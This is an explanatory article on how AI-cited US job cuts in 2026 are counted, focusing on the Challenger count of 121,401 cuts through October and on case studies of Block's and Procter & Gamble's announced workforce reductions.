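# AI as a stated reason for US job cuts in 2026: the count of 121,401 and what it says about programmers

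## How job cuts are counted in the United States

US employers cited artificial intelligence as a reason for 121,401 job cuts they announced from January through October 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. The count covers all occupations and is based on what employers said about their own plans. No government agency counts jobs lost to AI.

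An announced job cut is a position that an employer says publicly it will eliminate. The number of announced cuts can differ greatly from the number of people who lose their jobs.

A hypothetical firm with 10,000 employees announces 1,000 job cuts. It eliminates 300 vacant posts, cuts another 400 through attrition by not replacing people who quit or retire, and lays off 300 people. Over the same months it hires 200 people for other work. The firm announced 1,000 job cuts but laid off 300 people, and its payroll fell by a net 500, to 9,500.

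The effect on unemployment depends on what people do after they leave. Federal statistics count people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work, and have looked for work in the past four weeks. Workers waiting for recall from a temporary layoff also count. Suppose that 120 of the 300 dismissed workers start new jobs at once and 30 give up looking. If the 400 who left by attrition all retired or moved straight to other employers, unemployment rises by 150. If the 200 new hires had all been out of work and looking, it also falls by 200, for a net drop of 50 after an announcement of 1,000 job cuts.

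In a note on the April 2026 figures, the exchange operator CME Group (2026) warns that an announced job cut may only eliminate an unfilled or planned opening, may take months to carry out, and may never happen.

### What the official sources measure

The federal number closest to what most people mean by layoffs comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly survey of about 21,000 workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* defines "layoffs and discharges" as involuntary separations that the employer initiates. This includes firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs as well as downsizing. Quits are counted separately, and retirements fall under "other separations". The invented firm would therefore report 300 layoffs and discharges, and its 400 departures by attrition would be split between quits and other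 separations. Its 300 vacant posts would show up as a drop in job openings only if it had been actively recruiting for them.

JOLTS counts an outside contractor's workers on the contractor's payroll, so a company that ends an outsourcing deal and uses software instead reports no layoff of its own.

A WARN notice is an advance warning of a large layoff, and takes its name from the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989) apply to businesses with at least 100 employees, generally not counting part-timers or anyone with less than six months' service in the past year. Such an employer must give 60 days' notice to the workers or their representatives, the state and the local government in either of these cases:

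- It closes a site, or a whole unit within one, and at least 50 people lose their jobs.
- It lays off at least 50 people at one site who make up a third of the staff there, or at least 500 people whatever their share.

Foreign sites and ordinary government agencies fall outside the law, and voluntary departures and retirements do not count toward the thresholds.

Those thresholds can exempt large cuts at big offices. If the invented firm's 300 dismissals all fall at a site with 2,000 staff, they are 15% of the workforce there, and federal law requires no notice unless the cuts shut down a whole unit. At a site with 800 staff, they are more than a third, and the firm must give notice. Enforcement is weak. All penalties and settlements go through the courts, and the Department of Labor can only issue rules and guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and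 Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. Employers do not have to tell the federal government why they are cutting jobs, although New York has added a question about automation to its own form.

Each week the Department of Labor publishes the number of people who applied to their states for unemployment insurance, a count that is a by-product of the benefits system. Workers who quit usually do not qualify, graduates who cannot find a first job have no previous job to base a claim on, and some people who could claim never do. State offices ask why a job ended because eligibility depends on it, but the answers are broad ones such as "lack of work", "quit" or "fired".

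The two best-known sources of job data are a survey of households and a survey of employers. For the household survey, interviewers ask a sample of people each month whether they are working, in what occupation, and whether they are looking for a job. The unemployment rate comes from their answers. The employer survey counts jobs on payrolls and is the source of the monthly headline figure for jobs gained or lost. Hires minus separations in the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) should roughly equal that figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *JOLTS Frequently Asked Questions* describes the two measures as tracking each other well over time, with gaps in the short run.

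| Source | What it measures | What the invented firm would add |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger report | Positions that employers announce they will eliminate | 1,000, in the month of the announcement |
| JOLTS | Openings, hires and departures at sampled workplaces | 300 layoffs, 400 other departures and 200 hires, if the firm is in the sample |
| WARN notices | Large layoffs and closings at a single site | 300 or none, depending on where the dismissals fall |
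| Unemployment insurance claims | People who apply for benefits | Up to 300 |
| Household survey | Whether people work or look for work | 150 more unemployed, less any new hires who had been unemployed |
| Employer survey | Jobs on payrolls | A net fall of 500 |

None of the official sources has a field for recording AI as a cause of job cuts. The JOLTS form, for example, has six lines: employment, openings, hires, quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations. This is partly because officials built these systems to pay benefits, warn towns and track total employment.

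Adding a box marked "AI" to the form employers fill in would not produce a reliable count of jobs lost to AI. The payroll clerk who fills in the form knows how many people left but may not know why the board wanted fewer of them, and the dismissed worker may know even less. Much of AI's possible effect on employment also involves no dismissal, as when a company decides not to replace a departing programmer. Counting that as a job lost to AI requires an estimate of how many people the company would have employed without AI, and an employer filling in a form can at best guess.

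Economists who look for AI's effects in official or payroll data therefore tend to compare occupations instead of asking about causes. They score each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work AI can do or is being used to do. Some rate an occupation's tasks one at a time, while others use records of what people use AI for. The economists then check whether employment in high-scoring occupations has changed differently from employment elsewhere. A high score does not predict job losses. If AI does half of a programmer's tasks, each programmer gets more done for the same pay, so an employer might want fewer programmers or more.

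### How Challenger makes its count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas sells executive coaching and outplacement, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Its customers include companies that make layoffs, and its widely reported monthly count of job cuts is good publicity. The firm therefore has a commercial interest in the count, but it is unclear whether that interest would raise or lower the share of cuts attributed to AI.

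The firm's researchers first look for job-cut announcements in public statements, government filings and other sources, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Job cuts driven by AI may be underreported* (2025). CME Group says the count is based on mass-layoff data from state labor departments. Those data cannot be the only source, because the firm's total for 2025 includes more than 300,000 government cuts, most of them federal, and WARN does not apply to federal agencies.

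Each monthly total comes from a small number of announcements. The *Challenger Report* for October 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025) recorded 153,074 cuts from nearly 450 separate plans. In March 2025, roughly 350 plans produced 275,240 cuts. A few very large employers can therefore determine whether a month's total is high or low, while a company that lets people go in small batches over a year may never enter the count.

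Challenger, Gray & Christmas then assigns each cut a reason. Its *Challenger Report* (2026) for June lists 24 reasons, from AI and contract loss to avian flu. The figures for the first half of the year add up exactly to the total of 443,604, so the firm counts each position once, under a single reason. Its reports for October 2025, December 2025 and June 2026 contain no rule for choosing a reason when an employer gives several. If an employer mentions AI, weak demand and a reorganization in the same memo, the firm could put all the cuts under any one of them or divide the cuts among them.

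The categories also overlap. "Closing" and "restructuring" describe what an employer does, while "tariffs" and "artificial intelligence" are reasons for doing it, so a company can restructure because of AI. Only 1,837 cuts in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of the total, had no reason listed. Perhaps employers nearly always give a reason, or perhaps the researchers sometimes infer one from a vague statement, but the published reports don't include enough detail to tell.

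The firm sorts cuts into 30 categories by the employer's industry. Its reports have no table of occupations, so nobody can tell from them how many of the 121,401 cuts were programmers' jobs. A programmer who loses a job at a bank is presumably counted under "Financial", and a recruiter who loses one at a software company under "Technology".

Challenger, Gray & Christmas assigns job cuts to states by the location of the layoff or of the company's headquarters, whichever the announcement gives. Its *Challenger Report* (2026) for December 2025 lists 303,778 cuts for the District of Columbia in 2025, a figure that makes sense only because the federal government is based there.

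How the firm counts worldwide cuts is the least clear part of its method. It describes its subject as cuts by "U.S.-based employers", which could mean jobs in the United States or jobs anywhere at American companies. In the June 2026 report, the state figures add up to the national total, so every cut in the count is assigned to a place in the United States. But if an American company announces 10,000 cuts worldwide and gives no breakdown by country, the firm has to estimate the domestic share, enter all 10,000 under the headquarters state, or leave the announcement out. Its reports contain no rule for this.

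The firm counts job cuts in the month the employer announces them, however long the plan runs. Its latest report, Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, mentions a Procter & Gamble plan that runs to 2030 among November's news. The firm does not appear to revise its totals when employers later shrink or drop their plans. Its totals for January through October 2025 are the same in the October 2025 and June 2026 reports, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each JOLTS estimate a month later and opens five years of data to revision each year. The firm's count also includes some people who leave by choice, since employers identify some of the cuts as early retirements or similar offers.

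### AI as a separate reason

Challenger began tracking AI as a separate reason for job cuts in 2023. Fortune (2024) described the category as covering both cuts that employers made because AI had replaced tasks and cuts that freed money to hire people with AI experience. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, still drew that distinction when he commented on the April 2026 figures, saying that the money for the roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the individual jobs. So an AI-cited cut, meaning an announced cut that Challenger records under AI, may eliminate a position whose work no AI system does.

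The firm also uses an older category, "technological update". In the first half of 2025 it recorded about 20,000 cuts for technological reasons and only 75 explicitly for AI. Its researchers suspected that the larger group included some AI cuts, and IT Brew's *Worries about AI coming for your job might not be overhyped* (2025) quotes the firm as saying that "many companies categorize related changes more broadly." The firm's tables for that year used the label "Technological Update (possibly AI)". By June 2026 the bracketed text had changed to "(automation)", with no explanation in the report.

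Few cuts are now recorded under the older category, "technological update". It had 20,219 cuts in 2025, almost all of them in the first half, and only 1,353 in the first half of 2026. Some of the rise in AI-cited cuts may therefore come from employers or the firm's researchers writing "AI" where they would once have written "technological update". This cannot explain most of the rise, because AI-cited cuts in the first half of 2026 alone were about five times the older category's total for all of 2025.

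## The Challenger count of AI-cited cuts, 2023 to November 2026

Challenger recorded 71,825 AI-cited cuts from 2023, when it began tracking AI as a reason, to the end of 2025. It recorded 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026. Most of the 2026 cuts came between March and July, and half of the rest came in November.

The firm's reports and press coverage of them give a figure for every month of 2026 except February and September. The figures for those two months, and the combined figure for 2023 and 2024, are calculated by subtraction from the running totals.

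| Period | All announced job cuts | AI-cited cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 1,483,035 | 16,989 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| January 2026 | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7.0% |
| February | 48,307 | 4,680 | 9.7% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25.3% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 25.8% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 39.8% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 30.6% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 32.8% |
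| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 6.5% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9.2% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 2.9% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 27.9% |
| January–October 2026 | 617,189 | 121,401 | 19.7% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 20.6% |

Employers attributed few job cuts to AI in the first two years. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) puts the total number of AI-attributed cuts since 2023 at 184,538. Subtracting the 54,836 cuts in 2025 and the 112,713 recorded in 2026 up to that point leaves 16,989 for 2023 and 2024 combined.

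More than half of the 2025 total, reported in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) for January, came from October. Employers cited AI for only 75 cuts in the first half of that year. They cited it for 31,039 in October, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025), and for 142 in December.

The 2026 figures are nearly as uneven. May's 38,579 is the highest monthly count since tracking began, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *AI Drives Highest Job Cuts in Technology Sector Since August 2024* (2026), and is nearly a third of the 121,401 cuts recorded through October. March through July account for 83% of that total. August and September add only about 7,400, and International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) gives October's figure as 1,265, the lowest of the year. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍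 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, puts November's figure at 20,992, which is more than twice the previous three months combined.

The drop in AI-cited cuts from 10,970 in July to 1,265 in October most likely reflects when a few large employers happened to announce cuts, since AI systems did not get worse at office work over those months. November's jump may also be due to timing, and some of the cuts announced that month may be years away.

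Employers' willingness to cite AI also changes. In the July report, Andy Challenger said that citing AI can win over investors but drive away staff and applicants. He said companies had gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively, and he expected them to become more careful as regulation took shape. If he is right, the monthly count could rise or fall without any change in what AI does inside these companies.

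### Why AI's share rose while total cuts fell

Employers announced 617,189 job cuts from January through October 2026, 44% fewer than the 1,099,500 announced in the same months of 2025 (Trading Economics, *October US Job Cuts Reach 22-Year High*, 2025). AI-cited cuts rose from 48,414 to 121,401, or from 4.4% to 19.7% of all cuts.

Most of the fall in the total comes from the federal government. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, drove large reductions in the federal workforce. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025) attributes 293,753 cuts through October of that year to "DOGE Impact", a category for federal employees and contractors, and another 20,976 to the loss of federal money at private and non-profit organizations. Government-sector cuts fell from 307,638 in the first ten months of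 2025 to 23,794 in the first 11 months of 2026, which accounts for about 59% of the fall in the total.

Without government, announced cuts still fell by about a quarter, from 791,862 to roughly 594,000. Through August the same comparison showed a fall of only 15%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). It widened because October 2025 was an exceptionally heavy month, with 153,074 cuts, more than 90% of them outside government. Retail and warehousing account for much of the decline, while several other industries cut more than they had a year earlier. Challenger, Gray & Christmas gives these totals in the November report:

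| Industry | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 153,536 | 178,450 | up 16% |
| Consumer products | 43,337 | 51,131 | up 18% |
| Transportation | 16,777 | 45,685 | up 172% |
| Health care and health products | 48,557 | 45,082 | down 7% |
| Food | 34,165 | 41,912 | up 23% |
| Government | over 307,000 | 23,794 | down 92% |
| Warehousing | about 93,000 | 21,355 | down 77% |
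| Retail | about 91,000 | 20,932 | down 77% |
| Insurance | 5,973 | 13,921 | up 133% |

The sharp fall in federal cuts explains part of the growth in AI's share, but not most of it. If no government employer cited AI in either year, AI's share of non-government cuts rose from about 6% to about 20%. If employers had cited AI for the same 48,414 cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the smaller total of all cuts would still have raised AI's share from 4.4% to 7.8%. The rest of the increase, to 19.7%, came from growth in the AI count, which rose to about two and a half times its 2025 level.

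Part of that growth may reflect the shift away from the older "technological update" category, which held 20,219 cuts in 2025. In the July report, the version of that category marked "possibly AI" covers layoffs for which a company names new technology as the main reason and only alludes to AI. By the end of August 2026, it held 12 of the year's cuts, all nursing posts at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx. The nurses' union said AI software was replacing its members, which the hospital called misleading. By contrast, Challenger counted Visa's cuts under AI after the company announced a 7% reduction as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work.

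If every cut under "technological update" is counted as an AI cut, including the 1,353 that Challenger labeled "automation" in 2026, the AI total becomes 75,055 for 2025 and at least 143,758 for the first eleven months of 2026. The total nearly doubled under this broader definition, whereas the published AI count for January through November rose 160%. The broader definition probably overstates the 2025 total, since some of those technology cuts may have had nothing to do with AI.

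### When AI led the reasons

AI was the most-cited reason in each month from March through July. It took the lead in the year-to-date ranking after March, because it had started the year far behind, and lost that lead after July. In January, employers attributed fewer cuts to AI than to contract loss (30,784), market and economic conditions (28,392), restructuring (20,044) or closings (12,738).

| Through the end of | AI, year to date | Market and economic conditions, year to date |
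|---|---|---|
| January | 7,624 | 28,392 |
| April | 49,135 | 53,058 |
| May | 87,714 | 69,645 |
| June | 101,743 | 82,115 |
| July | 112,713 | 90,075 |
| August | 116,175 | 105,335 |
| September | 120,136 | lower than AI |
| October | 121,401 | higher than AI |
| November | 142,393 | higher than AI |

At the end of April, market and economic conditions were still the most cited reason for job cuts that year, at 53,058 (CBS News, 2026). AI took the lead in May, when employers cited it for 38,579 cuts and economic conditions for 16,587 (CME Group, 2026), leaving AI about 18,000 ahead for the year. Its lead reached 22,638 in July, then shrank by more than half in August, when AI dropped to fourth place for the month behind restructuring, market conditions and closings.

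AI remained the top stated reason for job cuts for the year through September, accounting for about 21% of the total, according to the Chinese financial news report *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (李, 2026). Market and economic conditions overtook it for the year in October. They stayed ahead in November despite AI's rebound, because employers attributed a third of that month's cuts to them and 28% to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

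The claim that AI is the leading reason for job cuts in 2026 was true of the running total from the end of May to the end of September, but has been out of date since October. AI also led in a year when the totals for other reasons were relatively low. The 121,401 AI-cited cuts recorded through October 2026 would have ranked no higher than fourth in the same months of 2025, behind "DOGE Impact", market and economic conditions (229,331) and closings (161,391).

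The ranking also depends on how Challenger draws its categories. At the end of August, AI led market and economic conditions by 10,840 cuts. But Challenger lists "demand downturn" (8,714) and "financial loss" (3,382) separately, and a company with falling sales could fit any of the three. Together they total 117,431, slightly more than AI's 116,175. Counting some restructuring cuts under AI would favor AI instead. Restructuring accounted for 73,649 cuts through August, and some of those companies may have been reorganizing around AI without citing it.

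In August, AI-cited cuts fell by about 7,500 from July, while restructuring cuts rose by more than 13,000 to their highest level since January. Some employers may have stopped naming AI and called the same sort of plan a restructuring. But there are more ordinary explanations. For example, telecommunications companies announced 4,113 cuts in August, nearly all from a single restructuring. The published totals don't show whether employers changed what they did or only how they described it.

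### Technology companies and AI-cited cuts

Technology companies announced 171,501 job cuts through October 2026, up 21% from the same months of 2025. These cuts were 28% of the total, more than in any other industry. The figure includes many people who are not programmers and many cuts that employers did not attribute to AI, so it is not a count of programmers who lost their jobs to AI.

International Business Times describes technology as the sector where most programmers work, but without figures by occupation, nobody can tell what share of the sector's cuts fell on them. A dismissed support worker adds as much to the total as a dismissed engineer.

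In comments on the March figures reported by CFO Dive, Andy Challenger said AI was visibly and actually replacing roles at technology companies, where it can take over coding. His firm doesn't publish a separate count of such cuts.

The technology total also differs from the AI count. The July and August reports list cuts by industry and by reason in separate tables, with none that combines the two. But even if all 121,401 AI-cited cuts through October were at technology companies, at least 50,100 of the industry's 171,501 cuts had another reason. In September, technology companies announced 10,799 cuts, while employers across the entire economy cited AI for 3,961.

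The two numbers were nearly equal in May, at 38,242 technology cuts and 38,579 AI-cited cuts, but they did not cover exactly the same jobs. Financial technology companies, which Challenger lists as a separate industry, announced 5,731 cuts that month and attributed most of them to AI. That leaves fewer than 36,000 AI-cited cuts for all other industries combined, so at least 2,500 of May's technology cuts must have been made for other reasons.

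Still, the overlap between technology cuts and AI-cited cuts was clearly large in the spring. Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026) reports that Andy Challenger called technology the main industry citing AI when he discussed the May figures. By contrast, health care employers announced 34,426 cuts from January through July 2026, and Challenger's firm recorded none of them under AI. The only AI-cited cuts it had recorded in that industry up to then were 39 at a California telehealth company in October 2025.

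Technology companies also announced plans to hire 19,751 people through August, the most of any industry and more than three times the 5,570 of a year earlier. The industry announced 155,126 cuts over the same months, but the difference between the two figures is not its net job loss, because companies make many hires and many cuts without announcing them.

The spring pattern did not continue in November. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts for all reasons, so at least 14,043 of the month's 20,992 AI-cited cuts, or two-thirds, came from other industries. Andy Challenger said that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI too, and were tying it to long-term plans for how they would get work done. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts for all reasons that month, their highest total since at least 2012, and insurers announced 5,711, their highest on record.

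## Block and Procter and Gamble: what employers mean when they cite AI

An employer that says it is cutting jobs because of AI could mean any of four things:

- AI already does the work that the departing employees used to do.
- The employer expects AI to do that work later and is cutting in advance.
- The employer is spending more on AI and is paying for it out of wages.
- The employer has other reasons to cut, and AI is the explanation that investors like best.

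Challenger counts all of these under one heading. Several can apply to the same announcement, and executives may not know how much each one contributed. The best available check is to compare what a company said about AI with its finances and with what it was saying shortly before.

### Block's cut from 10,000 people to 6,000

Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, announced on February 26, 2026 that it would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, explained the cuts in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, writing that AI tools had changed how to build and run a company, and that a much smaller team using them could "do more and do it better."

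Dorsey said Block was already seeing this internally. He also said the tools were improving faster every week and predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, so his case for the cut rests partly on a forecast. In the letter, he gave no figure for how much work AI had taken over and didn't say which jobs it could now do.

The timing suggests that the bet mattered more. Block had held an investor day only three months earlier, and someone on the earnings call asked why the cut was coming now. According to VectorShift's summary, Dorsey answered that AI models had become an order of magnitude more capable in December, and that reorganizing the company by function had given him the confidence to act. The cut came in late February, so Block had little time to establish that AI could do the work of 4,000 people.

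Block was profitable and growing when it announced the cut. Its gross profit rose 17% in 2025 to $10.36 billion, and its operating income was $1.71 billion. In Block's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks*, management called the cut "a choice about how we operate." The company forecast that gross profit would grow 18% in 2026, to $12.20 billion. If it keeps its staff near 6,000, that would be about $2 million per employee, roughly twice the 2025 figure.

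Block forecast that adjusted operating income, its own measure of operating profit, would grow much faster than that, rising 54% to $3.20 billion. It expected this measure to equal 21% of gross profit in the first quarter, so the figure would have to average about 28% over the rest of the year to reach the annual target. American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning* reports that most of the layoffs would take place in the first quarter, so the forecast improvement begins as the wage bill falls. Block's shares rose more than 20% in premarket trading the next morning, Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

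Block also had reasons to cut jobs that had little to do with AI. It had about 3,835 employees in 2019 and about 13,000 at its peak in 2023, according to the financial news site Parameter. Its headcount had already fallen by roughly 3,000 before Dorsey wrote his letter. Mason reports in *Jack Dorsey's Block slashes nearly half its staff in AI bet* that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its stock lagged, and that it had invested heavily in AI tools over the same period, including its own tool, Goose.

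Block was already cutting staff less than three weeks before the letter. Mascarenhas and Mason (2026), in *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*, reported on February 7 that the company was telling hundreds of employees during annual performance reviews that they might lose their jobs. Ten percent of the staff would have been about 1,000 people. If those jobs are part of the 4,000, Block had begun about a quarter of the cut as an efficiency measure before Dorsey attributed all of it to AI.

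Overhiring explains why Block had people to spare. It explains less well why the company went from cutting up to 10% of jobs to cutting about 40% within a month, after a year of strong growth. Dorsey's belief about what AI would soon be able to do could reasonably explain the increase. Block therefore best fits the group of employers that cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work, although its engineers were already using AI and its shareholders liked the plan.

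If Dorsey was right, Block should be able to keep growing with about 6,000 people. If it refills the same roles or hires contractors to do the work, he was wrong about at least some of those roles.

Block's announcement also shows how much a single employer can affect Challenger's count. Employers cited AI for 4,680 cuts in February, so if Challenger recorded 4,000 of Block's cuts under AI that month, Block accounted for about 85% of the total. But some of Block's cuts were probably outside the United States, because its letter says that some of the affected people were "entering into consultation", a step that employers in Britain and several other countries must take before large layoffs.

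SiliconANGLE (2026) described the same cuts as a restructuring meant to align the organization with its operating model and reduce complexity, so a researcher who had to pick one reason could have justified choosing "restructuring".

### Procter & Gamble's target for 2030

Procter & Gamble (P&G), the maker of Pampers and Gillette, said on November 19, 2026 that it would cut its product-supply workforce, including contractors, by 20% to 30% by 2030. Product supply covers buying materials, manufacturing, packaging and distribution. Luc Reynaert, who runs the division, presented the target at an investor day.

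Reynaert described mostly physical automation. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), a Dow Jones report, quotes him on the need for workers who can "scale and optimize these technologies" and never mentions AI. The company also wants a supply network that senses demand in real time and adjusts to it, which may well involve AI. At the same event, P&G's chief executive, Shailesh Jejurikar, spoke about the growing use of AI, but he was presenting the company as a whole, according to *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk* (Sellers, 2026).

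Some of this automation is already running. P&G has opened 15 facilities that operate without on-site staff and plans to extend the model across its logistics network, according to *P&G to cut manufacturing and logistics workforce by up to 30%* (Sunil, 2026). *P&G targets major manufacturing workforce reductions* (Business Quarter, 2026) describes how the company's Gillette factory in Berlin ran machinery for four hours overnight in 2024 with no technicians on site. The trade publication Supply Chain Dive counts Berlin as one of nine pilots. P&G's finance chief, Andre Schulten, said each automated shift could raise productivity by 15% to 60%, a range too wide to give much idea of how many jobs the method would eliminate across a whole network.

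The program also predates the November headlines. P&G had been working for several years on a plan it calls Supply 3.0, and had already set 2030 as the date for carrying it out. Reynaert told investors that the company "remain[ed] committed" to the savings and the workforce reduction, which suggests neither goal was new.

P&G also faces cost pressure. It expects higher commodity costs to reduce its after-tax earnings by about $1.4 billion in its 2027 financial year, and its earnings grew only 1% in the year to June 2026, the slowest since 2016. The company wants up to $10 billion in productivity savings over the four financial years to 2030, an average of up to $2.5 billion a year. It reported slightly more, $2.8 billion, for 2026. If the two figures are comparable, P&G plans to keep saving at about its current pace, with no visible acceleration from AI.

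The job cuts alone also cannot deliver the part of the savings that Reynaert is responsible for, up to $1.8 billion a year. Sellers estimates that the target means cutting 10,000 to 15,000 positions worldwide. To save $1.8 billion, those positions would have to cost an average of $120,000 to $180,000 a year each, which is a lot for factory and warehouse jobs in 35 countries. Dow Jones reported that only part of the savings would come from the workforce.

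P&G gave no headcount for the target, and it hasn't said which plants or countries are affected, how it will count contractors, or how much of the reduction will come from dismissals rather than attrition. If a company lost 5.4% of its workforce each year to quits and retirements and replaced no one, its workforce would shrink by 20% in four years. At 8.5% a year, it would shrink by 30%. P&G could plausibly reach at least the low end of its target while dismissing few people.

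This is separate from P&G's June 2025 plan to eliminate up to 7,000 non-manufacturing jobs over two years. P&G said then that it would make roles broader and teams smaller, partly through digitization and automation. It used much the same language about office work 17 months before its factory target appeared in a month when employers attributed many job cuts to AI.

### How a plan for 2030 appears in one month's count

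Challenger's November report mentions the P&G plan but gives no number for it. The industry and state totals still allow a fairly good guess. Challenger recorded unusually large increases in both consumer products and Ohio, where P&G is based. It recorded a similar pair of increases in insurance and in Illinois, where the insurer Allstate is based.

| Group | November 2025 | November 2026 | Increase |
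|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products, all states | 2,304 | 16,807 | 14,503 |
| Ohio, all industries | 1,380 | 15,790 | 14,410 |
| Insurance, all states | 649 | 5,711 | 5,062 |
| Illinois, all industries | 2,058 | 7,160 | 5,102 |

The increases for consumer products and Ohio differ by fewer than 100 cuts. Both are near the top of the range of 10,000 to 15,000 positions that Sellers estimated from P&G's worldwide manufacturing staff. The simplest explanation is that Challenger converted P&G's percentage into a number of cuts in that range and entered all of them in November, under Ohio.

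Other combinations would fit. Consumer products companies announced about 3,400 cuts a month from January through October, so if the rest of the industry announced cuts at that rate in November, P&G accounted for closer to 13,400. The number could also be nearer 10,000 if other Ohio employers announced more cuts than usual that month.

If this is roughly right, it helps show how Challenger counts worldwide cuts. P&G makes its products in 35 countries, so the American part of a 10,000-to-15,000-job target would be well below the full figure. A jump of more than 14,000 in Ohio makes sense only if Challenger assigned the global number to the headquarters state, or if several other large Ohio employers announced cuts in the same month.

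Challenger also seems to have recorded the plan under AI. Employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November. If P&G's entry was at least 10,000 and Challenger recorded it under another reason, the remaining cuts in consumer products and all the cuts in insurance and technology would total at most about 19,500. Even if employers cited AI for all of those, other industries would have to account for at least about 1,500 more. It is much more likely that the AI total includes P&G's cuts.

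P&G may therefore account for half to 70% of November's AI-cited cuts. Challenger has a separate category for technological change, which it labeled "automation" in June, and unstaffed warehouses and overnight robot shifts seem to belong there. If Challenger had put 14,000 P&G cuts in that category, the AI total for November would have been about 7,000, or 9% of all cuts instead of 28%.

So AI's return in November is largely due to a company that talked mainly about automation, may dismiss few people, and has until 2030 to reach its goal.

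The match between insurance and Illinois is weaker evidence, because insurers in several states could have announced cuts, but it fits the news about Allstate. 中财网 reports that the company is pursuing an AI efficiency program and plans to reduce its staff. An insurer that is still rolling out such a program is presumably cutting because it expects AI to do the work, at least in part.

The same article lists Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, and Atlassian, which sells project management software, with Block as technology companies that announced large cuts and cited AI in 2026. Any of the four meanings could apply to them. The claim that AI already does some of the work is easier to believe of software companies than of P&G, because they employ many programmers and Andy Challenger singled out coding when he said AI was actually replacing roles. That reasoning applies only to coding,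 so a software company that cuts recruiters and salespeople in the same announcement needs a separate argument for each group.

### Paying for AI out of the wage bill

Employers can spend the money from eliminated roles on AI even where AI isn't taking over the work, as Andy Challenger said of April's cuts. Such job losses are linked to AI whether or not it can do the job well.

Suppose a company with a fixed budget of $100 million raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $15 million. It has to cut $10 million elsewhere, which is equivalent to 50 jobs if an average employee costs $200,000 a year. The company might cut those jobs from customer support, where AI could do some of the work, or from an office it wanted to close anyway. In both cases the employees would have kept their jobs if the company had not wanted to buy AI, so "because of AI" is accurate.

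A cut of this kind could still be a mistake if AI brings in less than the company hoped, because the company would have given up 50 people's work for little return. It might then restore the jobs, which it probably would not do if AI had taken them over.

Neither Block nor P&G is a clear example of a company moving money from wages to AI. If Block were doing only that, its total costs would stay about the same. Its forecast points to a large rise in profit, so much of the money saved seems to be going to shareholders, though Block may well be spending more on AI too. P&G's finance chief said the savings were mainly for reinvestment, so that the company could grow faster than its market. Business Quarter reports that P&G is investing in brands, product development and commercial operations. Automation equipment also costs money, but P&G expects to recover that money through lower production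 costs.

Outsiders can rarely settle this from a layoff announcement. They would need to know how much the company spent on AI before and after the cut, and most companies don't publish that figure separately.

### The charge of AI washing

AI washing means attributing a layoff to AI when other reasons explain it better. Chief executives have a motive to do this because saying "AI lets us do more with fewer people" makes them sound as if they have a plan, and spares them from admitting that they hired too many people.

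Block is the strongest example for critics of the AI explanation. The company had more than tripled its staff in four years, its stock had lagged, and it was already cutting jobs for efficiency when it announced a far larger cut that it attributed to AI. Its shares then rose by a fifth.

The rise in Block's share price doesn't show that investors reward companies for citing AI. Block told investors that adjusted operating income would rise 54%, and a forecast like that would probably have lifted the shares whatever reason the company gave for the cuts. Isolating the effect of mentioning AI would require comparing similar cuts at similar companies, some of which cited AI and some of which did not.

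A version of the charge applies to P&G as well, though more to the people who describe the company's plan than to P&G itself. Brian Jacobsen, an economic strategist at Annex Wealth Management, questioned how much of the $10 billion in savings would come from new efficiencies and how much would only offset higher energy and freight costs. If rising costs pushed P&G to act, they are the reason it wants fewer workers, and automation is how it will manage with fewer. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because P&G couldn't run its plants with 30% fewer people without the machines, however much it wanted to save.

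Critics also point to the wider economy. Sellers notes that his publication, *HRD America*, compared the 121,401 AI-cited cuts with official labor data and found the link between AI and layoffs less clear than the count suggests. That is a good reason not to treat the count as a measure of AI's effect, but it is weak evidence that any given employer is insincere. The United States has more than 150 million jobs. Even if every AI-cited cut in 2026 had actually eliminated an American job and AI had taken over the work, the cuts would amount to fewer than one in a thousand jobs and would barely show in national totals.

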